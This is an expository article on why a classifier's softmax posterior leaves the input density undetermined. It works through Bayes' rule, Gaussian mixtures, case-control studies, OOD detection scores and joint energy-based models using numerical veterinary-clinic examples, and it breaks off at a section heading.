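# Why a softmax posterior does not determine the input density

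## Classifiers, Bayes' rule and Gaussian mixtures

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Most neural-network classifiers compute these probabilities in a final step called softmax, which turns one score per class into positive numbers that sum to 1. People often treat the largest probability as a measure of how much to trust the output.

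Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs and then gives it a photograph of an aeroplane. The output may well be "dog, 99%". This can happen even when the classifier is working correctly, because its probabilities for cat and dog must sum to 1 whatever the picture shows. (*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) uses a cactus as its example.) *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) attributes this behaviour to softmax's closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. Under that assumption, 99% is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture shows a dog rather than a cat. The question is whether it also carries any information about how unusual the picture is relative to the training set.

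### Bayes' rule and its denominator

Write x for the input and y for the class. Four quantities matter:

- The **class prior** p(y) is the share of each class before anyone looks at the input.
- The **class-conditional density** p(x|y), or likelihood, is how densely class y places inputs at x.
- The **input density** p(x) is the average of the class-conditional densities, with the class priors as weights. Other names for it are the evidence and the marginal likelihood.
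- The **class posterior** p(y|x) is the probability of each class once x is known. A softmax layer outputs an estimate of it.

Bayes' rule ties them together:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\sum_k p(x\mid k)\,p(k).$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so the most probable class can be found by comparing the numerators alone. Dividing by the denominator makes the results sum to 1 and removes the overall size of the numerators.

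Two of the four quantities are densities rather than probabilities. The probability that an animal weighs exactly 4 kg is zero, and only a range of weights has a positive probability. The density is the probability per unit of weight, so multiplying it by the width of a narrow range gives approximately the probability that the weight falls in that range. A density can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg peaks at about 4 per kilogram, although the area under it is still 1. Measured in grams, the same curve peaks at about 0.004 per gram. A density therefore means little without its units, and when each input has many measurements, the density is probability per unit of volume in many dimensions. The class posterior is a plain number between 0 and 1, because its numerator and denominator have the same units, which cancel.

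Suppose a veterinary clinic treats equal numbers of cats and small dogs. The cats average 4 kg and the dogs 10 kg, and both weight distributions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 kg. At 10 kg, the dog density is 0.1995 per kg and the cat density is 0.0022 per kg. The input density is half their sum, 0.1008 per kg, and the class posterior for dog is 0.0997/0.1008, or 98.9%. If only one patient in ten were a dog, the two class-conditional densities would not change, but the posterior for dog would drop to 90.9% and the input density to 0.0219 per kg.

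### Logits and softmax

A neural network does not usually compute any of these densities. Its last layer produces **logits**, one real-valued score z per class, and softmax converts them:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the logit for dog is 4.5 higher than the logit for cat, the probability of dog is 98.9%, whether the logits are 4.5 and 0 or 104.5 and 100. Adding the same quantity, called a **common offset**, to all the logits leaves the output unchanged.

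Bayes' rule has the softmax form. If each logit is the logarithm of its numerator, $z_k=\log[p(x\mid k)\,p(k)]$, the exponentials give back the numerators and their sum in the denominator is $p(x)$. So softmax can express any class posterior that gives every class nonzero probability. In the clinic, the two numerators at 10 kg have a ratio of 90 to 1, so these logits differ by log 90, or about 4.5. A trained network's logits need not equal the log numerators, because the posterior depends only on the differences between logits.

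### Models with and without an input density

Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, draw the standard distinction between two ways of building a classifier. A **generative** classifier learns the joint distribution p(x, y), typically by learning p(x|y) and p(y), and gets the class posterior from Bayes' rule. A **discriminative** classifier learns p(y|x) directly, or learns a map from inputs to labels without probabilities. Logistic regression, which applies softmax to linear functions of the input, is discriminative, as is an ordinary neural network with a softmax layer.

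The difference is easiest to see in what each kind of training maximises. For a single training example,

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x).$$

Generative training by maximum likelihood maximizes the sum of log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) over the training set. Discriminative training maximizes only the sum of log p(y | x), leaving out the log input density. A discriminative model does not specify p(x), so training has no estimate of it to penalize.

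There are good reasons for a classifier not to model the input density. Ng and Jordan cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly, without first modelling p(x|y). This also takes far fewer parameters. With 100 features and two classes, logistic regression has 101 parameters, while the generative model built from two Gaussians of the same shape has 5,251, most of which describe how the features vary together.

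The trade is not entirely one-sided, even for plain classification. Ng and Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error at least as low. But under some conditions naive Bayes gets close to its own, higher, limit with a number of examples that grows only as the logarithm of the number of features, where logistic regression may need a number proportional to it. Their experiments on 15 datasets broadly fit the prediction that naive Bayes can lead early and logistic regression overtake it later. All of this concerns classification error, though. A generative classifier also supplies an input density, through the sum in Bayes' rule, and error rates on cats and dogs give no credit for that. (Nor does having an input density make it a correct one. It is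 only as good as the class-conditional densities that go into the sum.)

### From Gaussians to a softmax of linear functions

The bell curve in the clinic is a **Gaussian**. For an input with d features its density is

$$\mathcal N(x;\mu,\Sigma)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big),$$

where the mean μ is the centre of the cloud of inputs and the covariance matrix Σ describes its width and tilt. A **Gaussian mixture** is a weighted sum of Gaussians. Here each class contributes one, with its class prior π as the weight:

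$$p(x)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

The clinic's weights follow a mixture of this kind, with one feature and two components.

Linear discriminant analysis is the generative classifier that assumes such a mixture and gives all classes the same covariance matrix Σ. Fitting it takes little work: count the share of each class, average the inputs in each class to get its mean, and pool the scatter around those means to get Σ. To find the class posterior, multiply out the square in the exponent and sort the terms by whether they depend on the class k:

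$$\log[\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma)]=\underbrace{\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}_{\text{linear in }x}\;\underbrace{-\tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log\pi_k}_{\text{constant}}\;+\;s(x),$$

$$s(x)=-\tfrac12x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x-\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi.$$

The term s(x) is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it, leaving a softmax of linear functions of x. In the clinic example, the log odds of dog against cat are 1.5x − 10.5, with x in kilograms. This gives zero at 7 kg and 4.5 at 10 kg, as before.

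The only term quadratic in x was in s(x), which dropped out. *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) expands the log of the class posterior in the same way, and there the term that does not depend on the class contains −log p(x) as well as the quadratic. If the classes have different covariance matrices, their quadratic terms differ, so they do not all cancel and the logits become quadratic functions of x.

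Equal-covariance Gaussians are sufficient but not necessary for linear logits, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, points out. Yes-or-no features that are independent within each class also produce linear logits, although they are not Gaussian. Logistic regression assumes the linear form and fits the coefficients directly, and *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) stresses that it makes no distributional assumption in doing so. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression to study how generative and discriminative classifiers differ. The two methods can arrive at the same linear coefficients and hence the same class posterior, but only linear discriminant analysis also gives a density for the 10 kg animal.

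### Two kinds of uncertainty, and inputs from elsewhere

At 7 kg the clinic's posterior is 50% cat and 50% dog, and weighing another million animals would not change that. This is **aleatoric uncertainty**, the uncertainty about the label that remains however many examples of the same kind one collects, because the classes overlap at x. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a new measurement can reduce it. A clinic that also recorded ear shape would have little trouble telling cats from dogs at 7 kg.

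**Epistemic uncertainty** is the part that more data would reduce. If the clinic had weighed only five dogs, its estimate of their average weight would be rough, and so would any posterior that relied on it. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing usage in physics and machine learning, finds that machine-learning researchers usually place this uncertainty in the parameters of the trained model. According to *JUCAL*, someone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at x, even if the probability were spread over several classes. That description does not directly involve the input density. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in how the field uses the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and proposes a replacement. The rough distinction is enough for the clinic, where overlap between the classes is a different problem from having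 weighed too few dogs.

The aeroplane is a different problem, an **out-of-distribution (OOD) input**, which comes from a different distribution than the training data. For a training set of cats and dogs, Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, counts foxes, ducks and houses as OOD, along with cats and dogs of breeds missing from the training photographs. *Radial Prediction Layer* instead uses the input density, and counts an input as novel if the probability of drawing it as a training example is close to zero. The two definitions differ slightly. A 10 kg badger is OOD under the first because it comes from outside the clinic's usual population, but it is not novel under the second because its weight falls where the input density is high.

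To test whether some score can pick out OOD inputs, researchers compute it for a set of in-distribution inputs and a set of OOD inputs and see how well it separates them. Two measures are common. Take a score that ought to be higher for in-distribution inputs, which is the convention in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey:

- **AUROC** is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.
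- **FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better.

A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. If the scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs are Gaussian with equal variance and the AUROC is 90%, about 43% of OOD inputs still pass the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. FPR95 is also defined in more than one way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) points to studies that instead set the threshold to detect 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly rejected.

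The class posterior gives the probability of each class for a given input x, but it does not determine the input density p(x). Two models can therefore have identical class posteriors and still assign densities to the same input that differ by many orders of magnitude.

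## Models with the same class posterior and different input densities

Suppose two classes have equal priors, and one model assigns an input x class-conditional densities of 0.2 and 0.1. A second model assigns it 0.000000002 and 0.000000001. Both models give class posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3, because with equal priors the posterior depends only on the ratio of the two densities. But the input density at x is 0.15 under the first model and 0.0000000015 under the second, a hundred million times lower.

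Even the class posteriors at all possible inputs, taken together, are compatible with any input density. Every density must integrate to 1, so a model that puts little density at one input must put more somewhere else, but it can do so without changing any of the posteriors.

### Any input density fits any class posterior

Let $r_k(x)$ be any class posterior, meaning that for each input x it supplies K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Let $q(x)$ be any density over inputs, chosen without reference to r. Multiply them to get a joint distribution:

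$$p(x,k)=r_k(x)\,q(x).$$

The products $q(x)\,r_k(x)$ define a valid joint distribution. They are non-negative, and their sum over the classes is $q(x)$ because the $r_k(x)$ sum to 1. Since $q(x)$ integrates to 1, the joint distribution has total probability 1. The model's input density is therefore $q$, and dividing the joint distribution by $q(x)$ gives $r_k(x)$, so its class posterior is $r$.

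Where q(x) is zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so the model's class posterior is undefined. A q that is positive everywhere, such as a Gaussian density, avoids this problem.

The model also has class priors and class-conditional densities like any other generative classifier:

$$\pi_k=\int r_k(x)\,q(x)\,dx,\qquad p(x\mid k)=\frac{r_k(x)\,q(x)}{\pi_k}.$$

The model with input density q and class posterior r generates data by drawing an input from q and then drawing its label with the probabilities r. The second step is the same for every q. Every joint distribution equals its class posterior times its input density, so every model with posterior r has this form, and each positive density q gives exactly one such model.

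For example, imagine a second veterinary clinic where the weights of all the patients together follow a single narrow Gaussian, with a mean of 7 kg and a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. At each weight, the share of dogs is the same as in the first clinic. Half of the patients are dogs, by symmetry, and the posterior for dog at 10 kg is again 98.9%. But the input density at 10 kg is now 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per kg, where the first clinic had 0.1008, about eight million times as much. Someone who had only a chart of the probability of dog at each weight could not work out which clinic it described. (The dogs' weights on their own are not Gaussian in the second clinic. Their density is the narrow Gaussian times the posterior for dog, doubled.)

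Statisticians have long used this product. In *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case–control sampling*, Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000) define the logistic regression model as a class posterior with a few coefficients times an input density about which they assume nothing. They call such a model semi-parametric because the posterior has a fixed number of parameters, while the input density can be almost any function.

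The two factors also stay apart when someone has to learn them from data. Liang, Mukherjee and West (2007), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling*, give the class posterior one set of parameters, φ, and the input density another, θ. Suppose that, before any data arrive, beliefs about φ are independent of beliefs about θ. Then, after seeing inputs X with labels Y and some further inputs Xᵐ without labels, the updated beliefs are

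$$p(\varphi,\theta\mid X,Y,X^m)=p(\varphi\mid Y,X)\;p(\theta\mid X^m,X).$$

The labels Y do not appear in the factor for θ, so labelling a million inputs already in the data set would sharpen the estimate of the class posterior without changing the estimate of the input density. Liang and colleagues focus on the other factor, which does not contain the unlabelled inputs, so unlabelled data cannot improve a classifier under these assumptions. Seeger (2002), in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*, derives the same result and notes that even knowing the parameters of the input density would not change beliefs about φ.

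### What the posterior fixes, and what would settle the rest

At each input, the class posterior fixes the ratios between the numerators in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\pi_j\,p(x\mid j)}{\pi_k\,p(x\mid k)}=\frac{r_j(x)}{r_k(x)}.$$

With K classes, the posterior at an input x determines only the K−1 independent ratios between the K numerators p(x, y). It leaves their sum, p(x), undetermined.

The posterior also fixes how the ratio of two class-conditional densities changes from one input to another. In the clinic with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the odds of dog against cat are 1 at 7 kg and 90 at 10 kg. If only one patient in ten is a dog, the odds are 1/9 and 10. Either way the odds grow by a factor of 90, which is called the odds ratio. The ratio of dog density to cat density grows by the same factor, because the priors are the same at both weights and cancel. Breslow and colleagues cite a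 1951 paper by Cornfield for the fact that the odds ratio is the same whether computed from p(y|x) or from p(x|y).

Knowing the class priors as well helps surprisingly little. The prior of class k has to equal the average of its posterior over the inputs, so a candidate density q must satisfy

$$\int r_k(x)\,q(x)\,dx=\pi_k\quad\text{for each }k.$$

Only K−1 of these K conditions are independent, because the priors sum to 1 and so do the posteriors. That leaves K−1 numbers to constrain an entire function. In the clinic, the only independent condition is that half the patients are dogs. This rules out many densities, but every density symmetric about 7 kg satisfies it, including the second clinic's narrow bell curve.

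Adding the class-conditional density of just one class settles everything. Bayes' rule for class 1, turned round, gives

$$p(x)=\frac{\pi_1\,p(x\mid 1)}{r_1(x)}$$

wherever $r_1(x)$ is above zero. Take the cats at 10 kg. Their density there is 0.0022 per kg, their prior is 0.5 and their posterior is 0.011, so the input density is 0.5 × 0.0022 / 0.011, or 0.10 per kg, in agreement with the direct calculation. The numerators for the other classes follow by multiplying p(x) by their posteriors.

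The prior is redundant here if the full posterior is known, because the right-hand side must integrate to 1 over all inputs and only one value of $\pi_1$ makes it do so. In the cat example, the integral of $p(x\mid\text{cat})/r_{\text{cat}}(x)$ is 2, so the prior is one half.

The priors are necessary when someone knows only the odds ratios. Breslow and colleagues rewrite the two-class logistic model to show this. Number the classes 0 and 1, and let g be the density of class 0. Then

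$$p(x,k)=\pi_k\,c_k\,e^{k\,\beta^\top x}\,g(x),$$

where $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the density of class k integrate to 1. The coefficients β describe how the odds change between inputs and leave out their overall level. The formula therefore needs three ingredients, namely the priors, one class density and the odds ratios. With all three unrestricted, this is precisely the same family of models as a logistic posterior times a free input density.

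In practice, the class density is the hard part to estimate, because p(x|cat) for photographs requires modelling what cat photographs look like, pixel by pixel.

### Medical diagnosis and case-control studies

In some applications it is an advantage that the class posterior leaves the input density free. In 1976 the statistician Dawid argued that medical statistics should take the probability of each disease given the symptoms as its main object of study. The usual approach was to estimate how often each symptom occurs among people with a given disease and then apply Bayes' rule. Dawid called the probabilities of disease given symptoms "diagnostic distributions". Seeger likewise calls discriminative classifiers "diagnostic" methods and places generative ones in the "sampling paradigm".

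One reason for Dawid's preference was selection bias, since the patients in a hospital's records are not a random sample of the sick. Suppose a patient with symptoms x enters the records with probability s(x), regardless of which disease they have. The joint distribution in the records is then proportional to s(x) r(x) q(x). The input density has changed from q(x) to something proportional to s(x) q(x), perhaps drastically, since people with a mild cough stay at home. The probability of each disease given the symptoms is unchanged, so the diagnostic distributions need no correction.

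They do need a correction if the diseases become more or less common. If the symptoms that go with each disease stay the same, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the factor by which the prior odds changed, as in the clinic with fewer dogs.

Case-control studies distort the sample on purpose. An epidemiologist studying a rare disease recruits one group of people who have it and another who do not, then records risk factors such as smoking. The study's design sets the share of sick people in the data, so the density of the risk factors averages the two groups with weights that don't match the population.

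Logistic regression can still estimate every coefficient except the intercept from case-control data. If the study recruits each sick person with probability $s_1$ and each healthy person with probability $s_0$, the log odds at every x shift by the same amount, $\log(s_1/s_0)$, which changes the intercept but not the slopes. The true intercept is not identifiable from case-control data alone. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that fitting the ordinary model, as if the study had followed people forward in time, gives both the odds ratios and their standard errors. According to Breslow and colleagues, Anderson had proved a version in 1972 for risk factors with discrete values, and Prentice and Pyke extended it to any distribution of the risk factors.

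Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, fit such a model to data on heart disease among white men in three rural areas of South Africa. The sample has 160 men who had had a heart attack and 302 who had not, so 35% are cases, while the prevalence in the region was 5.1%. The fitted intercept is −4.130. Correcting for the prevalence lowers it by about 2.29, to −6.42, so a man with a fitted probability of 50% in the sample would have a probability of about 9% in the region. The slopes for tobacco, cholesterol, age and the other risk factors need no correction, provided that recruitment did not depend on those factors.

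### Gaussian mixtures with a shared covariance

The general proof allows class-conditional densities of any shape, and the second clinic's densities were rather odd. If every class must be Gaussian, the input density can still vary while the posterior stays fixed, but only through a finite, though large, number of parameters instead of an entire function.

Start from a softmax of linear functions, with logits $w_k^\top x+b_k$, and look for all the Gaussian mixtures that have it as their class posterior. Each class has one Gaussian, and all of them share a covariance matrix Σ. Comparing these logits with the expansion for linear discriminant analysis gives two requirements for each class k other than the first:

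$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_k-\mu_1)=w_k-w_1,$$

$$\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\tfrac12\mu_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1=b_k-b_1.$$

To satisfy them, choose any mean $\mu_1$ and any covariance matrix Σ for class 1. The first requirement then gives the other means,

$$\mu_k=\mu_1+\Sigma(w_k-w_1),$$

and the second gives the priors,

$$\pi_k=\frac{\exp\!\big(b_k+\tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(b_j+\tfrac12\mu_j^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_j\big)}.$$

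These are positive and sum to 1, so the construction always works. Any Gaussian can serve as class 1, with the other classes and the priors chosen to reproduce the posterior.

With d features, the free Gaussian has d parameters in its mean and d(d+1)/2 in its covariance matrix, for a total of d(d+3)/2. For 100 features the total is 5,150, which equals the gap between the two-class parameter counts in the previous section. The gap stays the same with more classes. For example, with ten classes the mixture has 6,059 parameters and its posterior has 909. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 features, the class posterior would leave about 4.7 million parameters undetermined.

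### Three mixtures with one posterior

One feature and two classes are enough to see how much this matters. Give the classes equal priors, means of −σ² and σ², and the same variance σ². The log odds of the class with the positive mean are then 2x, whatever σ² is, so its posterior is always

$$p(+\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

The input density is half the sum of the two Gaussians, which simplifies to

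$$p(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big)\cosh x,$$

where cosh x is the average of $e^{x}$ and $e^{-x}$. Unlike the posterior, this depends on σ² heavily:

| x | Posterior for the positive class | Density, σ² = 4 | Density, σ² = 1 | Density, σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.027 | 0.242 | 0.704 |
| 1 | 0.8808 | 0.037 | 0.226 | 0.147 |
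| 2 | 0.9820 | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.00089 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0998 | 0.0022 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ |

At x = 4, all three models give the positive class a probability of 0.9997. With σ² = 4, this input is at the mean of the positive class. With σ² = 1, it is three standard deviations from the nearest mean, and with σ² = 0.25, it is 7.5 standard deviations away. The largest of the three densities at x = 4 is about 400 billion times the smallest.

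The models also differ in the probabilities they assign to ranges of inputs, which, unlike density values, don't depend on the units of the input. An input of 4 or more occurs a quarter of the time when σ² = 4, about once in 1,500 draws when σ² = 1, and about once in 60 trillion when σ² = 0.25.

At x = 0 the order reverses. The model with the highest density at 4 has the lowest at 0 because its two clusters are far apart, while the model with the smallest variance has the highest density at 0 because both its clusters are close to 0. The density is higher where the posterior is 0.9997 than where it is 0.5 in the first model, but lower in the other two, so a confident posterior does not imply either a high or a low density.

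With one feature, the free Gaussian has two parameters. The table varies only one of them and keeps the priors equal for convenience. If σ² stays at 1 and the means move from −1 and 1 to 3 and 5, the formula for the priors gives the positive class a prior probability of 99.97%. The posterior is still 1/(1+exp(−2x)) at every x, but the density is now 0.242 at x = 4 and 0.000003 at x = 0. An input at 0 is very rare under this model, yet the classifier still gives each class a probability of 0.5 there, just as it did when 0 lay in the middle of the data.

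*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) uses a similar mixture, with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1, to criticise the use of the largest softmax probability as a test for out-of-distribution inputs. This example compares inputs to a single model. At x = 2, the mean of one class, the largest probability is 0.9997 and the density is 0.2. At x = 8, the largest probability is within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1 and the density is 3 × 10⁻⁹. Because the largest probability is higher at x = 8, any threshold that accepts x = 2 also accepts x = 8.

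They also write the posterior of such a mixture with two different sets of logits. In the first, each logit is minus half the squared distance from x to the class mean, measured in units of the covariance. The second drops the quadratic term shared by all classes, which leaves linear functions of x. Softmax gives the same output for both, but the input density can be recovered only from the first. This matters for the energy score, which is computed from logits and used as a stand-in for log density.

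### Features that have nothing to do with the class

A feature can affect the density enormously without affecting the class posterior at all. Add a feature u that has the same density h(u) in every class and is independent of x within each class. The class-conditional densities become p(x|k)h(u), and h(u) is a common factor in every numerator, so

$$p(k\mid x,u)=p(k\mid x),\qquad p(x,u)=p(x)\,h(u).$$

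Suppose the clinic also records the temperature of its waiting room, which averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C and is unrelated to the animals. The density for a 10 kg patient is 0.040 per kg per °C when the thermometer reads 20 °C and 7.8 × 10⁻²⁴ when it reads 30 °C. The probability that the patient is a dog is 98.9% in both cases. This is correct because the 30 °C reading, though it may indicate a broken thermometer, is not evidence about the species.

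This describes the exact class posterior. A network trained on the clinic's records might learn a small weight for temperature by accident, and its output at 30 °C could then shift in either direction. That shift would come from a fitting error, which has no particular relation to the input density.

When Gaussian classes share a covariance, some directions in the input space usually affect the density but not the posterior. Hastie and colleagues rescale and rotate the inputs so that the shared covariance becomes the identity matrix, which turns each class into a round cloud of the same size. The K class means then lie in a space of at most K−1 dimensions. Distances at right angles to that space "contribute equally to each class", so a classifier can ignore them. With 100 features and two classes, one direction determines the posterior, but all 100 affect the density. Starting from a point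 in the space of the means, moving ten standard deviations in any of the other 99 directions multiplies the density by $e^{-50}$, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

The rescaling matters because a feature with the same average in every class may still be useful for classification. If it is correlated with a feature whose average differs between classes, it can help remove noise from that feature.

### Unequal covariances

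If each class has its own covariance matrix, the logits are quadratic in x, and the posterior contains some information about the shape of the classes. It fixes the differences between the inverse covariances, $\Sigma_k^{-1}-\Sigma_1^{-1}$, between the vectors $\Sigma_k^{-1}\mu_k$, and between the constant terms. One can still choose a Gaussian for class 1 and solve for the rest, but now adding the required difference to $\Sigma_1^{-1}$ has to give a valid inverse covariance for every other class. This rules out some very wide Gaussians for class 1 when a difference is negative in some direction.

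In one model, two Gaussian classes with equal priors are centred at zero and have variances 1 and 1/3, so their inverse variances are 1 and 3. In a second model, the classes are also centred at zero but have inverse variances 10 and 12 and priors of about 0.387 and 0.613. The inverse variances differ by 2 in both models, and with these priors the posteriors are equal at every x. At x = 2 both models give the second class a probability of 3.1%, but the input density is 0.028 in the first model and 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ in the second.

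### Assumptions that tie the density to the posterior

The posterior determines p(x) if the density is assumed to belong to a narrow enough family. Suppose an analyst knows that a single feature is Gaussian in each of two classes, with variance 1 in both, and that the classes have equal priors. A posterior of 1/(1+exp(−2x)) then implies that the means are 2 apart with their midpoint at 0, so they are −1 and 1, and the density at x = 4 is 0.0022.

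The calculation is correct, but a colleague who believes that the variance is 4 can apply the same steps to the same posterior and get 0.0998. The two answers differ by a factor of 45 only because the assumed variances differ. More evidence about the posterior could not settle who is right, since both models predict the labels equally well at every input. To settle it, they would have to estimate the density from how the inputs are spread out.

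Even this much knowledge is enough only because there is one feature. With d features, a known Σ and known priors give K−1 equations for the d coordinates of $\mu_1$. With 100 features and two classes, the single equation leaves 99 coordinates free, which are the position of the whole mixture along the 99 directions that are irrelevant to the class.

Liang and colleagues show that such a tie can also work in the opposite direction, with the density informing the predictions. In a Gaussian mixture, the same means, covariances and weights determine both p(x) and p(y|x), so the independence assumption behind their earlier result fails and unlabelled inputs become informative. They drew 175 points from a mixture of three Gaussians, with a continuous y in place of a class, and hid y wherever x lay outside −1 to 1. Adding the unlabelled inputs brought the predictions noticeably closer to those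 from the complete data. However, they fitted the same type of mixture that generated the points, so the tie held by construction.

When a model's assumption about the class densities is false, its input density can be badly wrong even though it classifies well. A simulation on Penn State's course page *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* illustrates this. Each class is a mixture of two Gaussians, but linear discriminant analysis fits a single Gaussian to each. Its error rate on test data is 23.2%, against 22.1% for logistic regression. At x = −4, however, the fitted discriminant model's density is about 115 times the true one. Anyone using that density to find unusual inputs would miss some very unusual ones, and could not easily tell this from the error rate.

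Seeger discusses a weaker assumption, the "cluster assumption", under which two inputs should have the same label if a path through regions of relatively high density connects them. If it holds, the boundary between classes runs through sparse regions, so a posterior near 50% is evidence of a low density. The mixture with σ² = 4 fits this description, but the one with σ² = 0.25 does not. Seeger notes that the assumption usually fails somewhere in the region of interest. It also helps little with the aeroplane that a classifier labels "dog, 99%", since that input may be far from both the training data and any boundary.

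Using one model for both the class posterior and the input density can also make each of them worse. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) fitted a mixture with one Gaussian per class to artificial data from three classes, with 4% of the labels wrong. They optimized the fit separately for the class posterior, the input density and the joint distribution, and got three different mixtures. The mixture fitted to the joint distribution gave practically no uncertainty about the label at a point that the wrong labels had made ambiguous. Seeger similarly reports that, in practice, simple models of each class often classify surprisingly well but produce posteriors that are too confident at most inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that a classifier should keep its softmax layer for the class posterior and get the density from a separate model.

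## Logits, their common offset and the energy score

Softmax divides the exponentiated logits by their sum, which removes their overall scale. If the logits are the log numerators of Bayes' rule, that sum is the input density. The input density might therefore be recoverable from a trained classifier's logits.

In the clinic with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the log numerators for a 10 kg patient are −2.31 for dog and −6.81 for cat. Their **log-sum-exp**, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, is −2.29, which is the log of the input density, 0.1008 per kg. Logits of 4.5 and 0, or of 104.5 and 100, give the same posterior, but their log-sum-exps are 4.51 and 104.51. Whether log-sum-exp reflects the input density therefore depends on how the logits got their common offset.

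### An offset with no effect on the loss

The common offset can be any function of the input, c(x). It cancels in softmax because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, $e^{c(x)}$.

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to the correct class y:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-z_y.$$

The offset raises both terms on the right by c(x), so the loss stays the same. Log-sum-exp on its own rises by c(x).

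Adding c(x), equal to log q(x) minus the current log-sum-exp, to every logit makes the exponentiated log-sum-exp equal any desired density q. The posterior and the loss do not change at any input. This restates, in terms of logits, the earlier result that any input density fits any class posterior. An offset equal for all inputs would be harmless, because only an offset that varies with x can change which of two inputs scores higher.

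### Training the offset to carry a density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put this freedom to use. They take an ordinary classifier network and define

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}{Z},$$

where Z is the integral of the summed exponentials over all possible inputs. Dividing the first by the second gives back the usual softmax. They call the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. An energy-based model is one that specifies a density only up to the constant Z, and the energy is minus the log of the unnormalised density.

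The definition turns the logits of any classifier into a density, provided Z is finite, but does not make that density match the data. JEM therefore trains the model to maximise log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x). Maximising the first term is ordinary cross-entropy training. The second term is hard to maximise because nobody can compute Z for images, but training can use its gradient, which equals the gradient of log-sum-exp at a training image minus the average gradient of log-sum-exp at images drawn from the model. Each update therefore raises log-sum-exp at real images and lowers it at images the model currently generates.

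Grathwohl and colleagues use Langevin dynamics to draw those images. The sampler starts from noise and repeatedly moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises log-sum-exp, then adds a little fresh noise. They keep partly finished images from one model update to the next, which cuts computation about tenfold but makes training less stable.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, JEM reaches 92.9% accuracy, against 95.8% for a plain Wide-ResNet, a standard image classifier. Much of that gap comes from JEM's lack of batch normalization, a common component that rescales activations. Removing it from the plain network raises the error from 4.2% to 6.4%, which leaves about 0.7 points for the joint training. JEM's developers later managed to train such models with batch normalization. The way the objective is split matters far more. When they trained the same model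 on log p(x|y) + log p(y), accuracy fell to 30.1%.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, adapted the idea to text, where Langevin steps do not work because words are discrete. They trained the network to tell real sentences from sentences written by a second language model, usually with eight generated sentences for each real one. With log-sum-exp as the score, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over nine test sets fell from 10.2 to 6.3 percentage points, with little change in accuracy. They defined the score so that the second model's probabilities cancel out of the training objective. As a result, log-sum-exp estimates the log of the ratio of a sentence's probability in the data to its probability under the second model. The same expression has a different meaning in JEM because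 JEM is trained differently.

### The energy score of an ordinary classifier

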